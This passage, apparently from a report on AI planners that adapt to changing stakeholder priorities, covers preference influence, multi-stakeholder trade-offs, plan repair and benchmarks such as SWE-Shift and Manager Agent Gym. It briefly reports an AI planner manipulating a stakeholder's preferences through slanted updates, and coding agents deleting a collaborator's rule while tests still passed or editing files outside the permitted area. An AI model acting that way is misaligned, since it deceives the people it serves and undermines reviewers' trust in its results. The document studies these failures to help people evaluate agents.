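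In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) build on this argument. They regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, and criticise ParetoUD because it would probably recommend inaction in most real settings. They would let a system pursue a person's wellbeing within limits on how it may change that person. One limit, inner coherence, caps the total conflict over time between the person's short-term wants and their longer-term goals or values. Another, reflective endorsement, caps how dissatisfied the person would be when looking back.

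The second limit has the same loophole as the final reward, because the person looks back with the preferences they hold at the end. A stakeholder whom the planner has led to prefer speed will endorse the Fast report. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and false beliefs, which would have to close this loophole. They offer an untested sketch, and somebody would still have to decide how much of each kind of change to allow.

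Their model does make one distinction a planner can use, between beliefs and preferences. Slanted updates change people's priorities mainly by giving them a belief, such as "our competitors will beat us". The planner can correct the belief and check whether the person still holds the new priority. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly distinguishes legitimate changes, such as those that follow careful thought, from changes that a developer might reasonably ignore.

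There is some evidence that AI systems change what people want from them. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that relationship-seeking AI can create demand for future AI companionship, and notes that developers usually collect preferences from single interactions. Companionship is very different from deadlines and budgets, so the finding may not apply to planning. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls it "preference laundering" when a system shapes the wishes it appears to serve.

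When priorities change, the planner should reread what it has told the stakeholder since they last confirmed the weights. If those messages were accurate and covered time, money and quality, the planner can treat the change as the stakeholder's own. If they left out something important, it should supply the missing facts and ask again. Switching to Fast by mistake loses 0.19, so if asking again loses 0.02, it is worthwhile when the chance that the full facts would reverse the decision is above about 11%. If the stakeholder still wants speed, the planner should comply, because refusing would repeat the fault of the initial reward by letting the planner decide which version of the stakeholder is the real one.

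A fixed format for progress reports would prevent some of these cases. Each report could give the expected delivery date and total cost, then the results of any quality checks, in the same order every time. Such reports are longer and duller, and readers can miss an urgent problem in them, so warnings need a separate section. No format is perfectly neutral, because whatever comes first may get more attention.

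The planner can also give advice, provided the stakeholder can tell it apart from the facts. If the planner thinks a short report would disappoint the board, it should say so once, with its reasons. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, similarly asks them to avoid flattery and manipulation, and accepts only the kinds of reliance that people would endorse on reflection.

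Developers can also reduce the incentive by scoring finished jobs with both the initial and the final weights and having someone review the jobs where the two scores differ most. In the slanted example, Fast scores 0.48 with the initial weights and 0.68 with the final ones. But honest changes of mind produce the same gap, so reviewers would spend much of their time on jobs where the planner did nothing wrong.

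### When two stakeholders disagree

One person can have conflicting priorities. Michael Schrage, in a whitepaper summarised by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes a finance chief whose strategic self wants to question assumptions before an earnings call, while the exhausted midnight self wants to be done with 17 open decisions. An agent told to "clear the queue" serves the exhausted self at the expense of the strategic one. Schrage asks whose ally the agent is, and on what authority.

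The same question is harder to avoid when the work is for two people. Suppose the market report is for a finance lead, who weights speed, cost and quality at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and a client lead, who weights them at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

| Plan | Finance lead's total | Client lead's total | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Cheap | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
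| Thorough | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Balanced | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Both leads would abandon Thorough, but they disagree about what should replace it.

**Averaging.** Fast and Cheap tie at 0.56, so any extra weight on either person breaks the tie. Harsanyi's 1955 paper on welfare and comparisons between people gave the classic argument for adding up individual scores. If each person and the group choose consistently under uncertainty, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's score must be a weighted sum of the members' scores. The theorem does not determine the weights, including how much the finance lead should count.

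Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If the client lead claims weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, Fast's average rises to 0.62 and Cheap's falls to 0.53. The finance lead can exaggerate in response, leaving the planner with two sets of weights that don't reflect the leads' actual priorities.

**Minimums and vetoes.** If the planner rejects any plan that scores below 0.45 for either lead, only Balanced remains. A minimum of 0.5 would eliminate all four plans. The 0.45 minimum protects the leads only slightly, since Balanced gives each of them 0.02 more than the other's favourite and 0.22 less than their own. If the company orders a report every month, alternating between Fast and Cheap would give each lead an average of 0.56, although one of them would be unhappy each month.

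An outright veto is riskier. If either lead can block any change to the current plan, each has a reason to hold out for their favourite. While they argue, the team keeps working on Thorough, the plan they both like least.

Asking the leads to rank the plans wouldn't settle their disagreement. With Thorough dropped, the finance lead ranks the plans Cheap, Balanced, Fast, and the client lead ranks them in reverse. Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, including that it works for any rankings, follows unanimous preferences and doesn't let one person dictate the result. The theorem doesn't apply to scores, because they show how strongly people feel, but the planner must then assume that 0.68 means the same to both leads.

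**Decision rights by subject.** The company could let the finance lead set the budget and the client lead set the deadline. On the scales used earlier, a limit of $14,000 and a deadline of day six leave only Balanced, which costs $13,250. Nobody has to compare the leads' feelings, and each lead decides about something they understand. But if the finance lead lowers the limit to $10,000, the only affordable plan is Cheap, which arrives on day seven or eight, so no plan meets both limits even though each lead acted within their rights.

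**Referring the conflict upward.** Someone with authority over both leads can make the trade-off that neither is responsible for. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) recommends human review or escalation when stakeholders demand opposite actions, and says that an AI system should explain any departure from users' expectations before it acts. Escalation takes a senior person's time and may delay the work. An idle day loses about 0.044 on the leads' average score, while moving from Balanced to either favourite gains 0.10. If the team has no other useful work, it could therefore wait two days for a decision, but waiting three would lose more than the move gains.

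The person who decides needs to see what each lead would give up. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) keeps the interests of a client and a wealth manager separate, with explicit limits, minimums and trade-off weights, and reports what the client concedes under them. For the market report, the planner would say that the finance lead would lose 0.24 under Fast compared with Cheap, and that the client lead would lose the same amount under Cheap compared with Fast. Reporting only the average of 0.56 would hide both losses.

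For most companies, the best combination seems to be decision rights and a named person to settle deadlocks. Averaging helps find plans worth discussing, but it leaves a political decision to the planner, possibly without its users knowing.

### Why LEMUR returns several policies

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in reinforcement learning. The agent does not know the true rewards and learns from several "teachers" with conflicting preferences. Each teacher compares pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, and the method trains a separate reward model on each teacher's answers. It then trains a group of policies, each with its own weights on the teachers, and returns the whole group.

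LEMUR keeps the reward models separate because merging them would hide the trade-offs and dilute expert knowledge. In the paper's example, ordinary operators can judge whether a robot has grasped an object, but only an expert can judge long-term wear. Comparisons also can't show how much each teacher should count. The finance lead's choices show what the finance lead wants, but not whether the client lead should give way. LEMUR therefore never learns the weights between teachers from feedback. It spreads them across the possible range and lets each stakeholder select a policy.

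LEMUR outperformed the existing methods the researchers compared it with in simulated tasks such as landing a spacecraft and closing a drawer. But stakeholders can each select a policy only if each can have their own robot, and the company is getting one market report. LEMUR's policies also maximise weighted sums, so for the two leads the same approach would return Fast and Cheap and leave out Balanced, the only plan that gives both of them at least 0.45.

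### Giving the planner rules about authority

AI companies already rank instructions by where they come from. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" that gives each instruction an authority level. Anthropic's constitution generally gives most trust to Anthropic, then to operators (the businesses that deploy the model), then to users. It treats instructions inside shared documents as information rather than commands. Neither ranking separates the finance lead from the client lead, since both would normally be users. But Anthropic lets operators expand or restrict what users may change, so the company deploying the planner could specify who decides what in the planner's standing instructions.

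It is uncertain whether the planner would follow them. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models on requests from several simulated people with different levels of authority. In their formula, the agent maximises a weighted sum of the users' scores, subject to rules it cannot break about whose request takes precedence and who may see what. The best models scored about 97 out of 100 at choosing which requests to follow, while GPT-5.4 scored 74. When users disagreed, accuracy in carrying out the chosen requests fell from 94% to 87% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 86% to 62% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models may do better, but a company should probably use ordinary software to check whether someone may change the budget, and use the model only to work out what that person is asking for.

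The tests measured obedience to a hierarchy that the researchers had fixed in advance, and obeying a hierarchy is easier than finding a fair compromise. Yang and colleagues warn against copying that hierarchy. They argue that authority should come from an explicit policy that people can inspect, and that users should be able to contest the planner's decisions. A planner that obeys the most senior person would let a director overrule the client lead on a deadline the director knows nothing about.

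### The people who do the work

A change of priorities also affects people who had no part in it. Suppose Fast needs 24 hours of an analyst's time and must be delivered on day two, so the analyst has to work two 12-hour days. If the analyst is on a salary, the company pays nothing for the extra hours, and a planner that considers only speed, cost and quality will not count them.

Adding a weight for workload would help, but a stakeholder's impatience could still outweigh it. A hard limit on working hours is safer, and it may lower the total only slightly. With a limit of eight hours a day, Fast arrives a day later and its total falls from 0.68 to 0.61, still far above Thorough's 0.37. If the planner can hire a freelancer for $1,500 to share the work, Fast keeps its original date and its total falls only to 0.66. The company then pays for the extra speed, instead of the analyst working longer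 days to provide it. Workers or their line managers should set the limit, for the same reason that the finance lead sets the budget.

Anthropic's constitution asks its models to be honest and considerate towards people whose instructions they do not follow, and to consider their wellbeing. This is a reasonable standard for how a planner speaks to the analyst, but it gives the analyst no say. Workers also need a way to report that a new deadline is impossible, and the planner should treat that report as a fact about the plan rather than as resistance.

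In *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams*, Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2026) wrote 27 guidelines based on a workshop with 15 experts and a review of 93 studies, then reduced them to 24 after testing them with ten more experts. The guidelines address the AI agent, the people working with it, the team's designer and the organisation. They include correcting agents that stray from the team's goals, auditing teams periodically and helping to manage relations between team members.

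The experts found the guidelines relevant to legal and coding work, but less so to a travel assistant, about which one expert asked, "Who is the team here?" Several recommendations came with warnings. For example, step-by-step explanations could lead people to rely too much on an agent, so the researchers changed "explanations" to "information" in one guideline. One expert said that real organisations also have procurement departments and unions, which the guidelines do not mention. A planner that rearranges shifts could therefore break an agreement it has no information about.

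All 25 experts worked at academic institutions. The study measured whether the guidelines seemed clear and relevant, not whether they improved anyone's work. None of the 24 headings covers what to do when two people with authority want different plans.

### Recording and confirming changes

Each time the weights change, the planner should record the old and new values, who changed them, why, and what authority that person had to do so. It should also keep the updates it sent beforehand, so that a reviewer can check whether the planner prompted the change. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes assistants that mistake another person's words for their user's own. Linking every change to an identified person makes such mistakes easier to find. Storing the record costs almost nothing, but people may stop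 making casual remarks if each one is recorded, and the planner relies partly on those remarks to notice changes. The record may also contain salaries or client details, so the company has to restrict who can read it.

Schrage proposes two similar measures that apply before the agent acts, but reports no test of either. An "Agent Charter" lists what the agent may decide alone and what it must refer to a person. A "Reflective Escrow" holds a decision and the reasoning behind it until somebody has reviewed them.

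A planner that held every decision for confirmation would be useless to a stakeholder in a hurry. Suppose the team would be idle for a day while the stakeholder confirms the switch to Fast. Waiting loses 0.067 if the request is genuine and 0.022 if it is a mistake, while switching without confirmation loses 0.19 if it is a mistake. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is above about 28%. If the team still has shared work to do in the meantime, the planner might as well confirm.

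These figures leave out switching costs, so they understate the cost of a mistake. The planner should therefore always ask for confirmation before making changes that would cancel contracts, delete work or spend money it can't recover, and the request should list exactly what will be lost. These requests should be rare, because people approve routine ones without reading them. The planner can make smaller changes straight away, tell everyone affected, and keep the previous version so that it can be restored if any of them object.

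## Revising the plan after a change

By the time the market report's planner decides to act on a change, several people are at work and part of the report is finished. The planner should then:

1. Restate the new priorities, including what has stayed the same, and get them confirmed if a mistake would be expensive.
2. Mark each piece of finished or half-finished work as keep, adapt or discard.
3. Score the options that remain, from today's position and with the new weights.
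4. Compare the gain from the best option with the cost of switching to it.
5. Tell every worker what has changed.
6. Check that nobody is still working to the old priorities.

Work continues while the planner does this, so it should first hold back anything the team can't undo, such as new bookings.

A restatement might read: "You'd now like the report as early as possible, even if the analysis is shorter. The budget and the check against last year's figures stay the same." The second sentence is meant to keep workers from dropping the check to save time.

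### Sorting the work already done

Suppose the stakeholder's message arrives at the end of day four. The planner might sort the work like this:

| Work so far | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned survey data and headline figures | Keep | Every version of the report needs them |
| Check of the figures against last year's | Keep | The stakeholder still wants accurate figures |
| Notes from the interviews held so far | Adapt | A shorter report can quote from them |
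| Half-written analysis chapter | Adapt | Its main findings can go into the summary |
| Questions drafted for the remaining interviews | Discard | Only the full analysis needs them |

Discarding work should mean that people stop working on it but keep the files. Storing them costs almost nothing, and the team will want them if the stakeholder returns to the old priorities. Before discarding anything, the planner should also find out who else relies on it, since the sales team, for example, may be waiting for the same interviews.

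### Scoring what is still possible

After four days, the team has spent $8,000 and can no longer deliver Fast on day two. These are its realistic options, with invented figures on the same scales as before (1 to 10 days and $5,000 to $20,000):

| Option | Delivery | Total cost | Quality score | Total with new weights | Total with old weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish Thorough | Day 8.2 | $15,500 | 0.95 | 0.370 | 0.670 |
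| Short report | Day 5 | $15,500 | 0.4 | 0.473 | 0.411 |
| Trimmed analysis, using only the interviews already held | Day 6 | $14,000 | 0.6 | 0.467 | 0.529 |

The trimmed analysis was not one of the original four plans. It is possible only because the team has already held some interviews, so a planner that just re-ranked those four would miss it.

The $8,000 and the analyst's four days are already spent whichever option the planner chooses, so they can't affect the ranking or justify finishing the full analysis. Past work is a reason to continue only if it makes the rest of the job quicker, cheaper or better, and the scores already reflect that. Past spending still counts towards a hard limit, though. If the stakeholder will pay no more than $15,000 in total, the trimmed analysis is the only option left.

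### When switching pays

If no work had been done yet, Fast would beat Thorough by 0.31 under the new weights, so switching is worthwhile if the loss from switching is smaller than that. In this example, switching delivers the short report on day 5 instead of day 1.9, and the 3.1-day delay lowers the score by 0.067 per day, or 0.207 in total. That leaves a gain of 0.103, which is also the difference between the two options in the table. The planner should use one method or the other, because scores calculated from today's position already include the delay, and subtracting it again would make switching look harmful.

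Neither calculation includes the disruption to people if the planner switches. Unlike past spending, this disruption can still be avoided. The analyst would have to drop a half-formed argument, and a writer who had kept day eight free would have to find time on day five. If avoiding this disruption is worth more than 0.103, the team should finish Thorough, even though nobody would choose it if they were starting today.

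The stakeholder may also change back. If that happens after the planner has switched, Fast scores 0.19 less than Thorough would have. With r as the probability of reverting, and no way to switch back, the net gain is

(1 − r) × 0.31 − r × 0.19 − switching cost = 0.31 − 0.5r − switching cost

At a switching cost of 0.1, this is positive only if r is below 0.42. With no switching cost, the limit rises to 0.62, which matches the earlier rule that the planner should prefer Fast once the probability of the new weights passes 0.38.

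Switching is safer when the team can switch back. Suppose the team has saved its work on Thorough and can return to it, so a reversal loses 0.05 instead of 0.19. The planner should then switch if r is below 0.58.

A partial change is another way to guard against a reversal. The short report scores slightly higher than the trimmed analysis under the new weights, but much lower under the old ones. If r, the chance of reverting, is above about 5%, the trimmed analysis has a higher expected total. The planner can't measure r precisely, but few stakeholders are so settled that it would be below 5%.

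### Repairing the plan or writing a new one

Researchers in automated planning distinguish plan repair, which edits the current plan, from replanning, which makes a new plan from scratch. They call the similarity between the old plan and its replacement "plan stability" and often measure it by counting the actions that appear in one plan but not the other.

In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) compared repair with replanning, using a repair method they built on LPG, an existing planning program. Repair kept more of the old plan and could produce the new one more efficiently. In *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, Tewari (2026) cites their results for the original plan's first step, which in a team contains the tasks people are about to start. On a benchmark about drivers and trucks delivering packages, repair changed 8.9% of the actions in that step, while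 replanning changed 66.0%.

The disruptions in that experiment all came before anyone began carrying out the plan. *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning* (Goldman, Kuter and Freedman, 2020) extended the LPG method to disruptions during execution and tested it alongside a new repair method on over 700 problems. Repair again kept more of the plan and took less computation.

Goldman and colleagues' own method stores the plan as a tree of tasks and subtasks, and records which earlier action each task relies on. After an upset, it works in three steps:

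1. It finds the first task that can no longer go ahead.
2. It reopens the smallest branch of the tree that contains that task.
3. It plans again from there, leaving everything the team has already done as it is.

This method suits a market report whose interviewees have withdrawn, but not a change of priorities. When the stakeholder decides that speed comes first, every task in Thorough can still go ahead, so there would be nothing for the method to repair. Goldman and colleagues left out changed goals, partly because they had no good measure of how large such a change is. After a preference change, the planner has to find the tasks that are no longer worth doing, and it can identify them only from the new scores.

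Other results suggest that the advantage of repair depends on the kind of disruption. In a trip-planning test in *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (2026), reusing the old plan after an attraction closed kept 81% of the itinerary, while planning from scratch kept 35%. In another comparison in the paper, the two approaches kept almost the same share of the plan (68.0% and 66.8%), and reuse lost slightly more value. Tewari also describes a travel benchmark by Yuan and colleagues, in which repair preserved 86–92% of the itinerary and replanning 57–65%. Replanning succeeded more often than repair only when several things went wrong at once and the strongest model did the replanning.

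#### A price on changing the plan

Tewari proposes a mathematical theory for choosing between repairing a plan and replanning. Under this theory, the agent should repair the plan after shallow damage and replan after deep damage. If even a new plan would not be worthwhile, the agent should give up on the goal or refer the problem to a person.

The number of tasks a team must recheck after a failure depends on how the tasks connect. If ten tasks form a single chain and one of them fails at random, the team has to recheck an average of 5.5 tasks, including the one that failed. If the same ten tasks form two separate chains of five, the average is 3. A planner that expects changes can therefore reduce rechecking by letting tasks run in parallel where the work allows it.

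The theory also puts a price on each task that a revision changes, to represent the cost to everyone who relies on the current plan. A repaired plan can then be the right choice even when a fresh one scores higher. The lowest price at which this happens is

(fresh plan's total − repaired plan's total) ÷ (tasks the fresh plan changes − tasks the repaired plan changes)

In the market report, the short report is close to a fresh plan and the trimmed analysis is a repair. Suppose the short report changes eight of the remaining tasks and the trimmed analysis changes three. The short report's advantage is then (0.473 − 0.467) ÷ 5, or about 0.0013 per extra task changed, which is worth roughly $100 on the cost scale. If changing a task costs the team more than $100 in lost time and goodwill, the planner should choose the trimmed analysis, even if the stakeholder certainly won't revert.

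Accounting for the disruption a new plan causes matters more as planning gets easier. Writing a new plan used to take effort, which gave people a reason to keep the old one, but a language model can write one in seconds. Tewari proves that when replanning takes no effort, the only reason to keep a plan is that other people or agents depend on it. A planner that ignores disruption would then replace its plan after almost every upset and score each new plan as an improvement.

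Tewari's model assumes that each repair makes the plan slightly harder to carry out, as when a report trimmed by three people still refers to deleted chapters. Once the accumulated difficulty outweighs what repair saves, the planner should rebuild the plan from scratch. The assumption that repairs add difficulty is plausible but untested, and a careful repair might make the plan simpler instead.

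Nobody has tested the theory on a working team. It defines damage as actions that have become impossible, so applying it to changed priorities means counting tasks that have lost their purpose as damage. The company still has to decide how much an analyst's interrupted week is worth.

### Extra people may not make late work faster

When speed becomes the priority, adding workers can slow the project down. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, warned in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. New people need training, which takes time from those who already know the work. Somebody has to divide the tasks again, and some tasks have to happen in sequence however many people are available. Communication also grows faster than the team, since three people form three pairs who may need to talk, while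 five people form ten.

For the market report, suppose one analyst has w days of work left and would need t days to brief a freelancer, after which the two could share the work equally. The job then takes t + w ÷ 2 days instead of w, so the freelancer helps only if w is more than twice t. The short report needs one more day of work. If the briefing takes half a day, hiring a freelancer saves no time at all. (The freelancer who kept Fast on schedule in the earlier example did so only because that calculation ignored briefing.)

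Brooks called his rule an outrageous oversimplification, and he based it on experience with software rather than an experiment. It applies best to work that is nearly finished and hard to divide. If eight days of work were left and the briefing still took half a day, the freelancer would save three and a half days. AI workers can read a brief in seconds, but somebody still has to write it and check that the pieces fit together.

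### How agents respond to an amended request

InterruptBench, a web-browsing benchmark that Zou and colleagues published in April 2026, also measures how quickly agents adapt to a new instruction. The main tests covered six language models. The researchers first let each agent work on the initial request and counted its actions. They then replayed the run, interrupted it with the new instruction after 60% of those actions, and let the agent continue.

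When the interruption added a detail, these were the approximate shares of tasks that each model completed:

| Model | Within 10 actions of the interruption | Within 30 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 38% |

The three open-weight models ended between 23% and 30%. Most of the agents that recovered did so quickly, so a planner could check on each worker soon after announcing a change. A worker that has made no progress by then will probably not make much later. Some agents also did a lot of work without making progress. On tasks that Haiku failed both with and without the new detail, it wrote about 2,600 more tokens (pieces of text) on average when it received the detail.

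The new detail itself rarely did harm. With it, Opus completed 91 of the 165 tasks, including 70 that it failed without the detail. It failed only one task that it completed without the detail. In runs with several updates, success generally rose with each one, because each supplied something the agent needed. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed just one fewer task after a third update, though Zou and colleagues describe this decline as a failure to integrate the update.

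These interruptions are milder than many real changes in priorities. Each set of updates turns the initial request back into the original task, so the user adds or corrects information without changing their mind about the goal. Zou and colleagues also say that the interruptions do not invalidate earlier progress, whereas some earlier work is invalidated when a stakeholder gives up depth for speed.

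One of their own examples comes close to doing so. An agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university in Pittsburgh and had entered the city centre as the starting point. The user then said the trip would start at Randyland, an art museum. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong journey. A planner makes the same mistake at the final check if it sends everyone the new deadline but leaves the old one in the project calendar, where the writer will look for it.

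### What happens when the workspace changes

The most demanding test of these steps is *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026), which gave 17 AI coding systems 120 scenarios in which something changed while they worked. At nine points in each scenario, the researchers saved the agent's exact state and ran it twice from there, once with a change and once without. Because both runs share the same history, the comparison shows whether an agent that would otherwise have succeeded still succeeds after the change.

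All 17 systems did worse with the change. GPT-6 Astra, the best of them, fell from 67.35% to 24.79%, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 62.01% to 18.33%. Astra succeeded with the change in only 30% of the cases where it had succeeded without it.

The size of the fall partly reflects stricter marking. After a change, an agent also had to complete any required recovery steps and look at the current state before editing. An agent that failed any one check failed the scenario. One agent made the correction a reviewer had asked for but failed because it had also edited a test file outside the permitted area.

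#### New constraints and revised goals

Two of the 12 kinds of change resemble what the market report's stakeholder might do. In one, the goal stays the same but the agent learns of a constraint that already existed, as it would if the stakeholder mentioned that the board never reads more than ten pages. In these scenarios, 13 of the 17 systems scored zero on the paired measure, which normally requires success both with and without the change. Fable 5.1 scored 16.2% and Astra 14.9%.

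In one such case, involving the mathematics library SymPy, the agent finished without ever looking up the new requirement. It therefore couldn't carry out the first step of the procedure, which is to restate the new priorities.

The other kind is a revised goal, which is the closest match to a change of priorities. Huang and colleagues describe in detail two of these cases that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted. It failed both, but it also failed the matching runs without the change, so the cases can't show how much harm the revision did.

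One case shows how a revision can go wrong. It involved Pylint, a program that checks code for problems, including duplicated passages. The original goal was to switch off the duplicate check when a setting was zero. The revised goal was for Pylint to do no work at all on that check, not even reading the files. The agent stopped Pylint from reading the files, but Pylint still ran the comparison later. This is a failure of the final check. The equivalent in the market report would be cancelling the interviews while the analyst is still waiting for them.

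#### Changes in code, tools and evidence

Among the other kinds of change, agents coped best when another person had edited the code. Kimi-K3 scored 63.5% when a user changed the part it was working on, and Astra scored 57.3% when a collaborator changed something that part indirectly relied on. Every system scored zero when a tool or its login session changed, and also when the evidence it had been given was out of date. The changes may not have caused these failures, because an agent that can't do the original task also scores zero. GPT-5.6 Sol failed all four audited cases of these two kinds even without the change.

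One audited case shows why passing the tests is not enough. An agent was asked to make Django, a toolkit for building websites, cancel out two database instructions when one undid the other. While the agent was working, a collaborator added a shared rule for deciding when Django may combine such instructions. The agent used the rule at first, but later deleted it and wrote its own direct comparison instead. All 39 of the original tests passed because they didn't check for the rule, but a separate check found that it was missing. When the collaborator made no change, the agent completed the same task successfully.

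While sorting the existing work, the agent mistakenly discarded something that was still valid and belonged to somebody else. A planner could make the same mistake by cutting the comparison with last year's figures to save half a day. The report would arrive early, read well and pass any checklist written for speed. As part of the final check, somebody should therefore confirm that every item on the list of work to keep is still there.

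In two other cases, the agent failed at different steps. In one, it restored its access to up-to-date evidence but edited the code without looking at the evidence. A planner makes the same mistake when it asks the analyst for new completion dates but scores the options with the old ones. In the other, a new worker process had replaced an old one partway through the task, and the agent's repaired program still accepted a confirmation from the old process. This is like accepting a chapter from a freelancer who never heard about the change. Dating each brief and asking workers which one they followed would catch this mistake at the final check.

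#### Late changes and fresh briefs

In *SWE-Shift*, the strongest systems did worse when the change came late. Astra's paired score was 20 points lower when the change came at one of the last three positions than at one of the first three, and Fable 5.1's was 15 points lower. Several weaker systems did slightly better with late changes. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with late updates in InterruptBench, probably because updates in that benchmark leave earlier work valid, while a change in *SWE-Shift* may require the agent to rework it. This explanation is uncertain because the two benchmarks also use different models and tasks.

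Huang and colleagues also tested ways of telling an agent about a change, using five of the systems. They first added a notice that something had changed, then a fresh look at the current state, and finally removed the conversation from before the change. Together these steps raised the paired score by 6 to 9 points. Removing the old conversation gave the largest single improvement in four of the five systems. Raising the limit on each run from 4 million tokens to 16 million helped less, adding at most 0.3 points.

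For AI workers, a planner should probably replace the old brief instead of adding a correction at the end of a long conversation. The new brief has to say that the stakeholder has confirmed the change, and what to keep, since the worker will no longer remember why those parts mattered. Human workers will still remember the old brief, so the planner should tell them plainly what to stop doing and ask each person to reply with their current task and deadline. Even with all three additions, the five systems succeeded in only 11% to 18% of cases, so a good brief doesn't replace the final check.

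## Testing whether a planner copes with changing priorities

A check at the end of one job shows whether that job's report is in order. To test whether a planner generally copes with changing priorities, a tester has to score many jobs, and the scores depend on which of the stakeholder's preferences the tester uses.

Suppose three planners each work on the market report, and the stakeholder's priority changes from quality to speed at the end of day four. One planner finishes Thorough anyway. Another switches to the short report, the closest remaining option to Fast. The third ignored the stated priorities from the start and delivered Fast on day two.

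| What the planner did | Total with the initial weights | Total with the final weights | Loss with the weights in force at each decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished Thorough | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Switched to the short report | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Delivered Fast on day two | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.19 |

The last column compares each choice with the best one available at the time. Thorough was the right choice on day one, so the planner that finished it loses points only for carrying on after day four.

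A different planner does best in each column. Scoring by the initial weights is fair if the planner caused the change, for example by slanting its updates, or if the request came from someone with no right to make it. Otherwise it penalizes a planner for doing what the stakeholder asked. Scoring by the final weights measures how useful the report was when the job ended, but it also rewards luck, since the planner that delivered Fast had no reason to expect the change.

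The fairest way to judge the planner's choices is to score each decision by the weights in force when it was made. However, if the stakeholder's priorities change on day four and the stakeholder says nothing until day six, this method penalizes the planner for two days in which it may have had no evidence of the change. The method also does not measure preparation, so a planner that booked every interview on day one loses no points for leaving itself fewer options. A tester should therefore also report the total under the final weights.

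### Regret against a planner that hears at once

Regret measures how much a planner lost by responding late or badly. The comparison is with an informed planner that cannot see the future but learns of each change the moment it happens, then picks the best option still available:

regret = w · V(informed planner) − w · V(tested planner)

Here w is the set of weights at delivery and V is the list of scores for what each planner delivered. If a job earns value every day, the tester uses each day's weights and adds up the daily differences.

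In the market report, the informed planner switches on day four and scores 0.473. A planner that detects the change a day later delivers the short report on day six and scores 0.407, so its regret is 0.067. A planner that never detects the change has a regret of 0.103. After a two-day delay, the short report would score only 0.34, so the planner should finish Thorough.

A planner with perfect foresight would have delivered Fast and scored 0.68. The informed planner scored 0.207 lower because of the change itself, so a tester shouldn't count that difference against the planner.

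Regret can be negative. The planner that delivered Fast on day two has a regret of −0.207 when priorities change from quality to speed, and 0.19 when they stay the same. If more than about 48% of the test runs contained this change, a planner that ignored the stated priorities and always chose Fast would beat the informed planner on average. The tester can prevent this by including plenty of runs without a change and some in which priorities change from speed to quality.

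### Manager Agent Gym

Manager Agent Gym, a simulator that Masters and colleagues released in October 2025, comes closest to testing the planner's whole job. It has 20 workflows, including a product recall, a marketing campaign and a banking licence application. The paper describes five to seven weighted preferences per workflow, but for several workflows it lists only quality, speed and cost. Workers join and leave during the job, and the simulated stakeholder's weights can change.

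In the standard pattern, speed matters most at first, then quality, then compliance. The priorities change about a third and two thirds of the way through. A manager could learn to expect that order without noticing anything the stakeholder did.

The simulator reports five metrics:

- **Preference alignment** is the weighted sum of the scores on the stakeholder's preferences.
- **Constraint adherence** falls with each broken soft constraint, and is zero if the manager breaks a hard one.
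- **Goal achievement** gives points for 10 to 25 deliverables, with more points for critical ones.
- **Stakeholder management** scores how well the manager communicates. One part takes away a point for each message up to ten, but a manager that never contacts the stakeholder gets zero for the whole metric.
- **Completion time** is the number of simulated hours.

Masters and colleagues tested three managers built on GPT-5. One reasoned about its next action at every step, one assigned all the tasks at the start, and one had to take a randomly chosen type of action. The researchers ran each workflow five times with a limit of 100 manager actions.

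| Manager | Goal achievement | Constraint adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 0.313 | 0.589 |
| Everything assigned at the start | 0.502 | 0.475 |
| Random actions | 0.135 | 0.432 |

Surprisingly, the manager that never revisited its plan achieved the most. Masters and colleagues suggest that a manager's interventions can do harm. Waiting for human workers also slowed the step-by-step manager, which took 46.9 simulated hours on average. The limit on actions may have mattered too. In a sample run from the paper, the step-by-step manager used 24 of its first 30 actions to assign one task each, while the other manager assigned every task at once.

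This result is weak evidence of how well a manager copes with changing priorities, because the points for deliverables do not depend on the stakeholder's weights. A manager can earn all of these points while ignoring every change in the weights.

Preference alignment is a more relevant measure here. When Masters and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with GPT-4.1 in the step-by-step manager, alignment stayed about the same, at a low to moderate level. GPT-5 achieved more of the goals and planned much more actively. It split tasks into smaller ones 217 times, compared with 15 for GPT-4.1, and added 234 dependencies between tasks, compared with 9. GPT-4.1 sent more than twice as many messages. So neither better planning nor more communication clearly brought the work closer to what the stakeholder wanted.

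The reported runs do not isolate the effect of changing the weights, because Masters and colleagues did not repeat the workflows with the weights held constant. Their formula for alignment also doesn't specify which weights apply after a change. Low alignment could therefore come from poor work as easily as from a missed change. For the market report, a planner that never noticed the change scores 0.37, and so does one that switched immediately but delivered a poor short report (quality 0.2) a day late.

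### What newer models do on related tests

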